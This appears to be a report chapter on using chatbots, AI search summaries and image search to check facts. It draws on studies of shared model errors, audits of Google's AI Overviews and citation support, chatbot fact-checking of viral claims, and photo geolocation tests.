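Software engineers met this problem forty years ago. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. If the versions failed independently, two would hardly ever fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

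Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and the worst was right 99% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The programmers had made the same mistakes independently. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities, so recruiting from two did not prevent them.

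Advocates of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that some critics had misdescribed it. They had originally concluded only that voting may still improve reliability, but by less than the assumption of independence predicts. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to stop their programs from failing together.

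AI models have more in common than those students did. Shared training data is a likely reason, but this is hard to test because companies rarely publish what they train on.

Shared developers and designs are easier to study. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models' wrong answers matched 6.6 percentage points more often when the models came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often when they had the same base architecture. Both effects are modest compared with the average match rate of 42%, so most of the overlap remains even between apparently unrelated models. A chatbot's brand can also be a poor guide to the model behind it. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

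Some wrong answers are plausible enough to mislead several models. In the Colombian test, every model missed a question whose correct option was "none of the above" and another whose correct option was "both", because the models tended to choose a specific answer instead. Other questions depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained or on a document they had not been given. A second model that lacks the same information has no advantage on such questions.

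Faults in a test can also look like shared errors. One of the ten hardest Colombian questions had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". If an answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. The test's format can also make models' errors match. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options in a test of 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from differences in overall skill, was a preference for particular answer letters. That pattern depended on one small model, so it can't account for much of the agreement elsewhere, but it is a reason not to treat every matching error as a shared false belief.

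Knight and Leveson suggested that testing software may remove the odd mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave the subtle ones that many make. Something similar could explain why better AI models share more of their errors. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main explanation. The trend toward shared errors was stronger in models that had received extra training to follow instructions, which suggests that this training makes them more alike.

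Finally, models tend to rate their own output too highly. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research that found this, and they found the same tendency when models rate answers from similar models. This is another reason not to let a chatbot check its own answer. Even with a different chatbot, it is safer to ask the question without including the first answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite experiments in which models gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly alone, after seeing other models apparently agree on a wrong answer.

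### When a second model helps

Shared errors limit what a second model can add, but it can still help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) provides the most direct comparison, in an experiment on finding mistakes in AI-written work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. Reviewers had to find the 150 errors.

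Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session without the original conversation, found 64 errors between them (42.7%). One fresh Claude review and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The individual results show where the gain came from:

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| Found by both of these reviews | 35 |
| Found by at least one of them | 85 |
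| Missed by both | 65 |

The two models also tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 86 of the 150 errors (57%), but it missed 65 of the 94 that Claude had missed (69%). If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85.

The gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different model. GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as Claude did in two attempts. On the 29 items where they could be compared, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, despite being a different model. This suggests that a strong second chatbot is a better choice for a layperson than a weak one from an unfamiliar company.

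These results also call for caution because Song is the sole author and the records of the Claude reviews are partly unverified. The records contain no raw model output, and he excluded one set because he couldn't confirm where its text came from. The 56.7% is also the best result among several pairings of the same reviews. Mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude-only pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%, so even the worst mixed pair did slightly better than the best Claude-only pair.

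Language could also have affected the scoring. The items were in Korean, and a program scored the reviews partly by matching Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. The program may therefore have failed to give credit for some errors that Claude found. Song acknowledges this problem, and it is serious enough that someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

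The experiment also tested asking the same chatbot to look again, which is what many people do first. A second review in the same conversation scored significantly worse than one in a fresh session, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. Starting a fresh session is an easy improvement, but Claude's fresh reviews still overlapped more with each other than with GPT-5.4's.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) adds some evidence that variety among models matters apart from their skill. Models read transcripts of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and had to interpret a teammate's actions. In 9.0% of cases, every copy of Claude Opus misread a teammate who had received a hint. In a mixed group of Claude models, this happened in 7.5% of cases, even though the members were individually less accurate. Variety reduced shared errors in this case, though the gain was small and the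 task narrow.

Knowing in advance which models will fail together would be useful. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou looked for clues in how models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program, of the kind that makes zip files, could shrink two models' answers together, since texts that share many patterns compress well together. They then counted how often the same pairs of models gave identical wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

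Pairs of models whose writing had less in common shared fewer errors on all ten tests, after allowing for the models' ability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086, about half as much, for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance predicts.

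Similarity in meaning was a poor guide by itself, so someone who chooses two chatbots because they seem to say different things in everyday use may gain little independence. The compression method could help companies that combine models, but an ordinary user can't easily apply it.

### What disagreement tells a user

When two chatbots give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong. The reader can conclude this without knowing anything about floods, and with more certainty than she can conclude anything from their agreement. But the disagreement doesn't tell her which chatbot to believe.

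Unlike the checkers in the worked example, real checkers sometimes reject true answers, so a rejection doesn't prove that an answer is false. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of true answers and 90% of false ones. Out of 900 true answers and 100 false ones, it rejects 45 true and 90 false. A third of the rejected answers are true, so the reader should stop relying on a rejected answer but shouldn't assume that it is false.

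If two chatbots answer the same yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 90% of the time, they will disagree on 18% of questions. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the reader's confidence in the first answer should fall from 90% to 50%. On a question with many possible answers, such as a death toll, they could disagree and both be wrong.

She could ask more chatbots to break the tie, but she should then expect more disagreement. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often independent, equally accurate advisers split, with at least two on each side. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the panel still splits about 61% of the time.

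What matters in this idealised case is the margin. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand and each adviser is right with probability p, then

odds that the majority is right = (p ÷ (1 − p))^margin

If each adviser is right 70% of the time, an eight-to-six vote gives odds of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)² that the majority is right, which is a probability of 84.5%. A unanimous panel of two gives the same probability, because the other twelve votes in the larger panel cancel out.

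Shared errors make this calculation unreliable. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, they also make disagreement rarer. Chatbots that hardly ever disagree may be very accurate or may be making the same mistakes, and the user sees a unanimous answer in both cases.

Models can disagree for trivial reasons. In Song's experiment, about 9% of the outside models' false alarms seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, according to an unvalidated keyword count. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A chatbot without web access could likewise reject a true report of last week's flood because the flood happened after its training. However, Ali found little sign that questions depending on the same missing knowledge go wrong together, as they should if missing knowledge is why models disagree, which people tend to assume.

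Before acting on a disagreement between chatbots, a reader should find out what they disagree about. If one gives a figure of 212 and another gives 160, she can start by comparing the figures' dates and sources, since both may have been correct on different days. Asking each chatbot for its source will help her more than asking a third which is right.

Engineers have long used disagreement in this way. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg in which two separately written programs controlled the signals. If their results differed, the system turned the signals red without determining which program was right.

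## Search summaries and chatbots as fact-checkers

If the reader leaves her two chatbots and types "Nepal flood 212 dead" into a search engine, the answer at the top of the page may also come from an AI system, but this one has links. If she can read a linked page and it supports the answer, she no longer has to rely on AI to check the claim. The value of a search summary, or of a chatbot that searches the web, therefore depends heavily on whether its answers match the pages it links to.

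### From question to linked answer

Both kinds of tool work in roughly four steps. Software turns the user's words into one or more search queries. A retrieval system fetches pages, or passages from pages, that seem to match. The language model uses this text and the question to write an answer. The system attaches links to parts of the answer to show where they came from. A mistake at any step can make the answer false, but the user still sees a fluent paragraph with links, just as they would if the answer were correct.

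Chatbots can be much less accurate when a user's question assumes something false. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit in which Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories. The best three answered about 94% to 96% correctly when given answer choices. In a smaller test without answer choices, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower. Suzgun and Zou then changed one detail in some of the questions so that each assumed something false. Four leading models that had scored 88% to 96% on the ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones.

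Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false assumptions in the questions but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok flagged fewer but answered the most questions correctly, because its searches often turned up the right facts anyway. A reader checking a death toll can avoid this risk by asking how many people the flood killed instead of "Why did the flood kill 212 people?"

Most errors on the ordinary questions came from retrieval. Suzgun and Zou used three AI models to sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8%, the chatbot failed to find a relevant page, and in 32.7% it found a page on the same topic with different facts and answered from that. One question asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. When chatbots did find the right page, they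 almost always took the right answer from it.

Accuracy on the Hindi questions averaged 79.3%, compared with about 89% to 91% for the other five BBC services. The most cited site for Hindi questions was the English Wikipedia. The audit didn't include Nepali, but a similar reliance on English sources could easily lead AI tools to miss a death toll that appeared first in the Nepali press.

Sometimes the system finds the right page but the model misreports it. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a user who asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him, but stated that there was no record of his induction. Another user asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The summary stated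 that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it.

The links can also be too weak to settle a question. The summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. The links led to a Facebook post that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A careful reader could have learned from these pages that the date was in doubt, which the summary didn't indicate.

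### True without support, and supported but false

An answer can be true even if the pages it links to don't support it. Google's summaries seem to take temperatures and rain forecasts from a live feed but link to weather pages that change all day. A reader who opens the page a few hours later may find a different temperature, even though the summary was right when Google produced it. A model may also add a true detail from its training that none of the linked pages mentions.

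Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, showed how easily a summary can match its source and still be false. He published a blog post ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put himself first, based on a win at a South Dakota championship that did not exist. A day later, Google's summary named him first and cited the win. Anyone who followed the link would have found that the post fully supported the summary.

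A reader who opens the linked page would therefore catch the error about Yo-Yo Ma but not the one about hot dogs. To catch that one, the reader also has to ask who wrote the page and how the writer could know. Google's spokesperson replied that most examples of this kind involve searches that people wouldn't really make. That is fair for hot dogs, but a layperson is also least likely to notice a planted page when the subject is obscure.

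### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Two studies from 2026 measured how often these summaries include claims that aren't in the pages they link to, and their results look very different. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April, and got an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. Searches phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches, so people who phrase a doubt as a question are especially likely to get an AI answer.

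An AI model split the summaries into 98,020 individual claims, compared each with the text of the linked pages, and classed 11.0% as unsupported. For 4.1% of the claims, a linked page contradicted the claim or the linked pages contradicted each other. For 7.0%, the retrieved text did not address the claim. One summary, for example, described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

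Oumi, an AI start-up, did the other audit at the request of the New York Times. Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the company searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 factual questions with known answers, and was able to assess 1,609 of the resulting summaries. Of these, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their links. Of the individual claims in the summaries, 67% were supported and 33% were not, three times the unsupported share that Xu and colleagues found.

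Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the questions. Trending searches cover topics that many people are writing about that day, and just over half of those in the first audit concerned sport. SimpleQA questions are deliberately hard. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept only questions that had led GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to make something up. There are probably fewer good web pages on such questions.

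The teams also checked summaries against different amounts of text. Many of Google's links lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi compared each summary only with those passages. Xu and colleagues used the full text of every page they could retrieve, so a claim counted as supported if its evidence appeared anywhere in a summary's sources, of which there were typically eight. Both methods are reasonable. Oumi's is closer to what a hurried reader sees after clicking a link, while Xu and colleagues' gives credit for support that a reader might need half an hour to find. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may use text outside the passages it links to.

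The two audits also defined a "claim" differently. By its own account, Oumi judged whole sentences, so a sentence with three facts fails if one lacks support. The other audit would count the same sentence as three claims with one failure. Neither team tried its method on the other's summaries, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of summaries had no unsupported claims. This is close to Oumi's 39%, but mostly by coincidence, because their summaries contained about 13 claims each and Oumi's about three. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, only 22% of 13-claim summaries would have no unsupported claims. The actual share is higher because unsupported claims cluster in some summaries. Still, a long summary with a low error rate per claim will often contain an error, so a reader who cares about one figure should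 check that figure.

Oumi's results also give a rough idea of how well support indicates truth. About 68% of the claims in correct summaries had support, compared with about half of those in incorrect ones. That is a ratio of only about 1.4, so under Bayes' rule support is weak evidence that a summary is correct. The figures are rounded, and many of the claims are side details rather than the answer itself, but the results are still a reason not to treat a matching link as proof.

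Press accounts of Oumi's work are unclear about its sample sizes. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, like the New York Times article, describes an analysis of 4,326 searches and reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Oumi's page shows that this comparison uses only the 158 questions for which it had usable summaries from both models. The 37% and 56% are also shares of all 158 summaries, and as shares of the correct ones they would be about 42% and 60%. The drop in support still looks too large to be due to chance, but it comes from a small and unusual set of questions.

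The widely repeated estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is less reliable. It applies Oumi's error rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year, as if every search produced a summary and every question were as hard as SimpleQA's. If summaries appeared on 13.7% of searches, as they did for trending searches, the same calculation would give about seven million an hour. Ordinary questions are probably easier than SimpleQA's, which would lower the number further.

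A Google spokesperson told Ortiz that Oumi's audit "uses one AI to grade another", relies on an old benchmark full of errors, and doesn't reflect what people search for. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the last point "somewhat valid". On the benchmark, Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. If so, errors in the answer key can't explain much of the audit's result. Those errors also have no bearing on whether the links supported the claims.

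The trending searches are harder to dismiss as unrealistic because people made them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Google responded to that audit by saying its summaries sometimes combine several pages and draw on additional background searches. This may explain how an unsupported claim could be true, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the links.

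The 11.0% may be too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect posts from social media and video sites, which some summaries cite. If the missing posts supported every doubtful claim in those summaries, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The changing weather pages also inflate the figure. Health summaries did better than average, with 94.8% of their claims supported.

### Checking the AI judges

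AI models did most of the scoring in both audits, so Google's complaint about one AI grading another should be addressed. The best way to do so is to compare some of the AI judge's verdicts with answers from another source, the same method that worked for the fuel gauge.

Xu and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast as their judge. Two people, one of them an author, independently reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 from each of five categories ranging from clear support to contradiction. They settled their few disagreements, and their final verdicts matched the judge's in 98 cases. They agreed with all 60 verdicts that counted against Google, so it is unlikely that more than about 5% of such verdicts are wrong.

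Both of the judge's errors were among the 40 verdicts of support, and both overstated the support. Because supported claims are so numerous, the unsupported share would rise from 11.0% to about 15.5% if 5% of them really had no support, and not just weaker support than the judge reported. The model that split the summaries into claims also left out 273 facts in a sample of 100 summaries, and nobody knows whether those facts had better or worse support than the rest.

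Oumi's check was less thorough. The company used GPT-5 to compare answers with the answer key, and used its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the answers were supported. Webb reports that people reviewed a small sample by hand, and cites 25 accurate summaries on which the support judge raised no false alarms and missed about 3% of problems. (The page names GPT-4 here instead of GPT-5.) Oumi also sells the technology behind the judge, so it had an interest in showing that the judge finds many problems.

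These checks answer the worry about circularity reasonably well for the first audit, because they compare the AI judge's verdicts with those of human readers. Deciding whether a passage contains a fact is also easier than deciding whether the fact is true, and a person can do it without expertise. But a check on 100 verdicts justifies confidence only in the judge's overall rate, not in a particular verdict or in other judges. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit that put citation accuracy at 40% to 80% across AI search and research tools, reported a correlation of only 0.62 between its AI judge's ratings of support and human ratings.

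Using human judges avoids relying on AI to check AI, but it costs more. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by European public broadcasters and the BBC, journalists assessed more than 3,000 chatbot answers about news and found a significant problem in almost half.

### When AI wrote the sources

Following a link lets the reader stop relying on AI only if a person wrote the page. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect through Pangram, an AI detector, which labelled about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot (27.8%), followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%).

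This result depends on another AI tool, so Allaham and Diakopoulos first tested the detector on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. It made no mistakes. With no false positives in 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate is probably below 1.5%. Even a rate of 1.5% would account for only about 240 of the 3,056 pages the detector flagged. But the human texts all dated from before 2022, and today's web pages may be harder to classify.

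The detector did worse on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written content. It missed about 31% of them, assuming AI wrote them all. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be closer to 23%, so Allaham and Diakopoulos present 16% as a lower bound.

AI-written pages can be accurate, and the audit didn't test whether the flagged pages were. But a layperson can't tell whether AI wrote the page she is reading. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no statement that AI had helped to write them. Factually.co, one of the sites with the most flagged pages, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". A reader who asks a chatbot about a rumour and follows its link to that site has consulted a second AI system while believing that she was checking the first against a source.

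Two chatbots that retrieve the same AI-written article can both repeat its mistakes and link to it as a source. Scrolling down from a search summary to the ordinary results only partly solves this problem. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 70.2% of the sites cited in a summary also appeared on the first page of results below it.

### Asking chatbots about viral claims

The audits of search summaries mostly used questions with settled answers. People who ask a chatbot about a viral post often want to know whether a claim still in dispute is true, and the chatbot's accuracy on such claims depends on what others have already published.

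Full Fact's trial shows this most directly, because the charity asked the chatbots its questions just before publishing each fact-check and again afterwards. Some of the 39 major errors it recorded in the first five months disappeared within days. Every model that had treated the fake picture of the Ryanair window as real gave a correct answer after the article came out. Grok had treated an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as real, and a Gemini model had repeated as true a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Once the articles were online, Grok and one Gemini model cited them in debunking these claims.

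Two Gemini models continued to treat a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission as real after the fact-check was online, and Grok continued to treat a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Grok also stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then generated the false claim that he was not the mayor.

The trial had no comparison group of claims that Full Fact left alone, so some answers may have changed by chance. Where a chatbot cited the new article, though, the article was fairly clearly the cause. In its defence, Google said it had retested the claims on its Gemini website after Full Fact contacted it, and that Gemini now debunked them consistently. Newer models may well be better, but the fact-checks were already online by then, so the retest doesn't show whether the model had improved or the answers had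 become available to look up.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault et al., 2026) examined fact-checks that people on X requested from Grok and Perplexity in 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

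The fact-checkers disagreed with each other so often that no chatbot could get close to 100% agreement with them. Grok's 54.5% is therefore not an accuracy rate, and Grok was not necessarily wrong on the other 45.5%. The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers may also be smaller than these figures suggest. Wack and Warren cite what seems to be a revised version of the study, with 188 posts, in which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

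Both versions tested models from 2025. Even a chatbot that matched the professionals would often disagree with the next professional a layperson asked, at least on posts like these. Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other false.

More recent figures are higher but not directly comparable with the 52.6%. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity reassess posts from early 2026, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These percentages leave out posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve and posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict. They also measure agreement between two AI systems, which may share errors.

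In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested chatbots and search engines with 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or actors aligned with them. On average, six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left a story unchallenged less often than a first page of search results did. The AI summaries in search engines left stories unchallenged more often than the results beneath them, although Google's did much better than Bing's.

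This is a good result for chatbots because the test was lenient towards ordinary search. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, while a real user might click on one bad link and stop there. Google disagreed with the method and pointed out that some of the failed answers still contained useful context. But such context can be of little use. In one answer, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

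Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist who tests these tools, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually improves its answer. He based this on experience, not measurement. Song found in an experiment that a second review in the same conversation did worse than one in a fresh session. Both may be true, because a chatbot that searches again can find pages it missed the first time, whereas Song's reviewers reread the same text.

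### Claims that nobody has checked yet

A new claim can still be easy to check. The chatbots in Suzgun and Zou's audit did well on same-day news because a BBC reporter had already reported the facts. Caulfield describes conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the articles and explained them in English, which helps people who would never have found them on their own.

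Search summaries and chatbots are less reliable when no one has checked a claim, or when the people who have are outnumbered. In research that NPR describes, Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This happens in the first hours after a flood, when witnesses and rumour accounts are already posting but the disaster authority is still gathering figures.

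People still want immediate answers, and chatbots provide them. Wack and Warren found that Grok replied to requests in a median of 59 seconds. They compared this with Community Notes, the system in which volunteers on X write corrections and rate each other's. Among the notes that X displayed, the median one appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post, and only 5.7% appeared before the question. Of the posts that people asked Grok about, 84.4% had no note of any kind.

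A chatbot is less likely to find a fact-check of a true claim than of a false one. X's rules don't allow it to display notes confirming that a post is accurate, and Wack and Warren cite a count in which "true" or "mostly true" verdicts made up 11% of PolitiFact's fact-checks and 29% of those by Snopes. If the toll of 212 is false, a chatbot may eventually find an article that refutes it, but if the toll is true, there may never be a fact-check and the chatbot has to rely on ordinary reporting.

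AI summaries may reduce the income that pays for that reporting. Xu and colleagues found ads on at least half of the pages Google's summaries cited, and those pages earn nothing from people who read the summary without clicking.

A checker can at least tell users when it has found nothing. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* describes a WhatsApp bot that a Nigerian journalism centre launched in 2024. The bot compares claims with articles from reputable media. If it finds no relevant article, it replies that there isn't enough evidence, and the centre's journalists can then investigate the claim and publish what they find.

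## Image search and chatbots that judge photographs

A reader who wants to check a photograph of a flooded street can upload it to an image search or give it to a chatbot and ask whether it is real. Either tool may give a place and a date, but the two usually produce their answers by different methods, and the method affects how much of the answer a layperson can check.

### Matching a picture and describing it

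Google launched Search by Image in 2011. According to Google's *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*, people could use it to find a picture's original source and where else it had appeared. Such tools compute a fingerprint for each picture, a string of numbers based on its colours, shapes and textures, and look for similar fingerprints in a database of pictures from the web.

One simple method for finding copies of a picture shrinks it to a grid of 64 grey squares and records a 1 for each square that is lighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. A smaller or blurrier copy gives almost the same 64 digits, so software can find copies by counting how many digits differ. Cropping moves the contents into different squares and can change many of the digits. Commercial tools use more elaborate fingerprints than these 64 digits and match cropped copies more reliably, but they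 can still miss a copy that is cropped tightly enough.

Image search gives the user a list of pages to open. According to Google's help page *Learn more about an image*, the "About this image" tab may also show when Google first saw a similar version and which pages had it much earlier than the rest. A layperson can judge this evidence because she only has to compare two pictures and read a date. Suppose she is checking a photograph said to show this year's flood. If the search returns a picture of a different flood, she can see that the two don't match. If she finds her photograph on a page from 2021, it can't show this year's flood, unless somebody added it to the page later. A match from this week proves much less, because that page may be repeating the caption she doubts.

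CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), a report on a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, explains that the chatbots tested generally described a picture in text, searched the web for that description, and refined the search until they reached an answer. But one description can fit many pictures. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a photograph of a house damaged in Morocco's 2023 earthquake for one from the early weeks of the war in Ukraine. Both pictures showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. Anyone who saw them side by side would notice that the kitchens were different, but someone who read only the chatbot's conclusion could not.

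Alberto Saiz's photograph of the floods in Valencia, Spain, taken for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024, illustrates both methods. Google's image search found news articles that had run the same picture, many of them with a clear credit. Perplexity started from a car's Spanish-format number plate, the buildings' stucco and stone, and the muddy brown water. It searched for floods that matched these details, identified Valencia, and then looked for photographers who had been there. It got the place, the date and Saiz's name right.

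Grok's Deep Research mode identified many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach", which narrowed its options to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. It chose Italy because the other clues pointed to Europe. Those clues were good evidence, but after the first mistake they made the wrong answer look more plausible. The Tow Center found that models that got the location wrong often then got the date and photographer wrong too.

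### When a search finds nothing

An image search can find only what is in its database, so it will miss a photograph that a witness took an hour ago or a fake that somebody generated this morning. It can also miss published pictures. *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024) reports that image searches returned results for only about 70% of the pictures in a news collection, although news outlets had published all of them.

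The choice of search engine also matters. In *No Exact Matches Found*, Hunter (2026) describes tests from September 2026 that began with a photograph of Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. Google's current image search, Lens, found no exact matches and suggested that the picture might be unique or not yet widely shared. Yandex, a Russian search engine, found the same file in three sizes on several websites.

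So an empty result means only that one search on one engine found no match. *EviScene* (2026), a system for checking what pictures show, instructs its AI agent to conclude only that its query found no matching trace. But in the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, on the grounds that a thorough search had not found it in reputable outlets and that such a striking scene would have been in the news.

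An empty image search result can be evidence that a picture is fake, but its strength depends on where the picture supposedly came from. Suppose a search finds nothing for 30% of published press photographs and nothing for any new fake. An empty result is then 3.3 times as likely for a fake as for a press photograph, which is modest evidence. If the picture supposedly came from a bystander's phone an hour ago, the search would find nothing whether it was real or fake, so the empty result doesn't help tell which it is.

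### Working out where a photograph was taken

Chatbots have an advantage with unpublished pictures because they can use what the picture shows. They have also become much better at locating photographs. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave a range of models 52 photographs that had never been online and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Both work for Bellingcat, which investigates events using publicly available material. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 km of the right location, and several models placed at least 10 within 1 km.

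None came close to finding the exact spot every time. An error of 25 km hardly matters to someone who suspects that a "Nepal" photograph is really from Japan, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a particular street flooded.

The best tool did better in a smaller test in November 2026. 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by fact-checkers at the Chinese news site known in English as The Paper, tested six tools on ten photographs that colleagues had taken in ten countries. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km. It placed six photographs within one kilometre but was more than 25 km out on three others, which the median doesn't show. The free version of Gemini, running the older Gemini 3, had a median error of 259 km. The fact-checkers ran each photograph only once and warn that chance may have affected the results.

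Before the test, they also rated how hard each picture would be to locate. The one they thought easiest showed a Los Angeles street with a legible bus-stop sign and a landmark building, but Gemini placed it in Japan. All six tools located a picture of medium difficulty to within a kilometre. So a layperson can't assume that a chatbot will be right about a picture just because the picture looks easy.

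A June 2025 Bellingcat test compared chatbots with Google Lens at locating 25 of the organisation's own holiday photographs. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's report on its second round, says that o4-mini-high clearly won this first round and that Lens beat most of the other models. According to CJR, two more OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also outperformed Lens. The best chatbots therefore beat image search at this task, but a person who picked a chatbot at random would probably have done better with Lens.

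The ranking changed within two months. In August 2025, Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of its search engine, came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the model it had replaced, so the older model's good result did not predict its successor's. Only AI Mode recognised the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk from a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel, while two versions of GPT-5 placed the scene in France.

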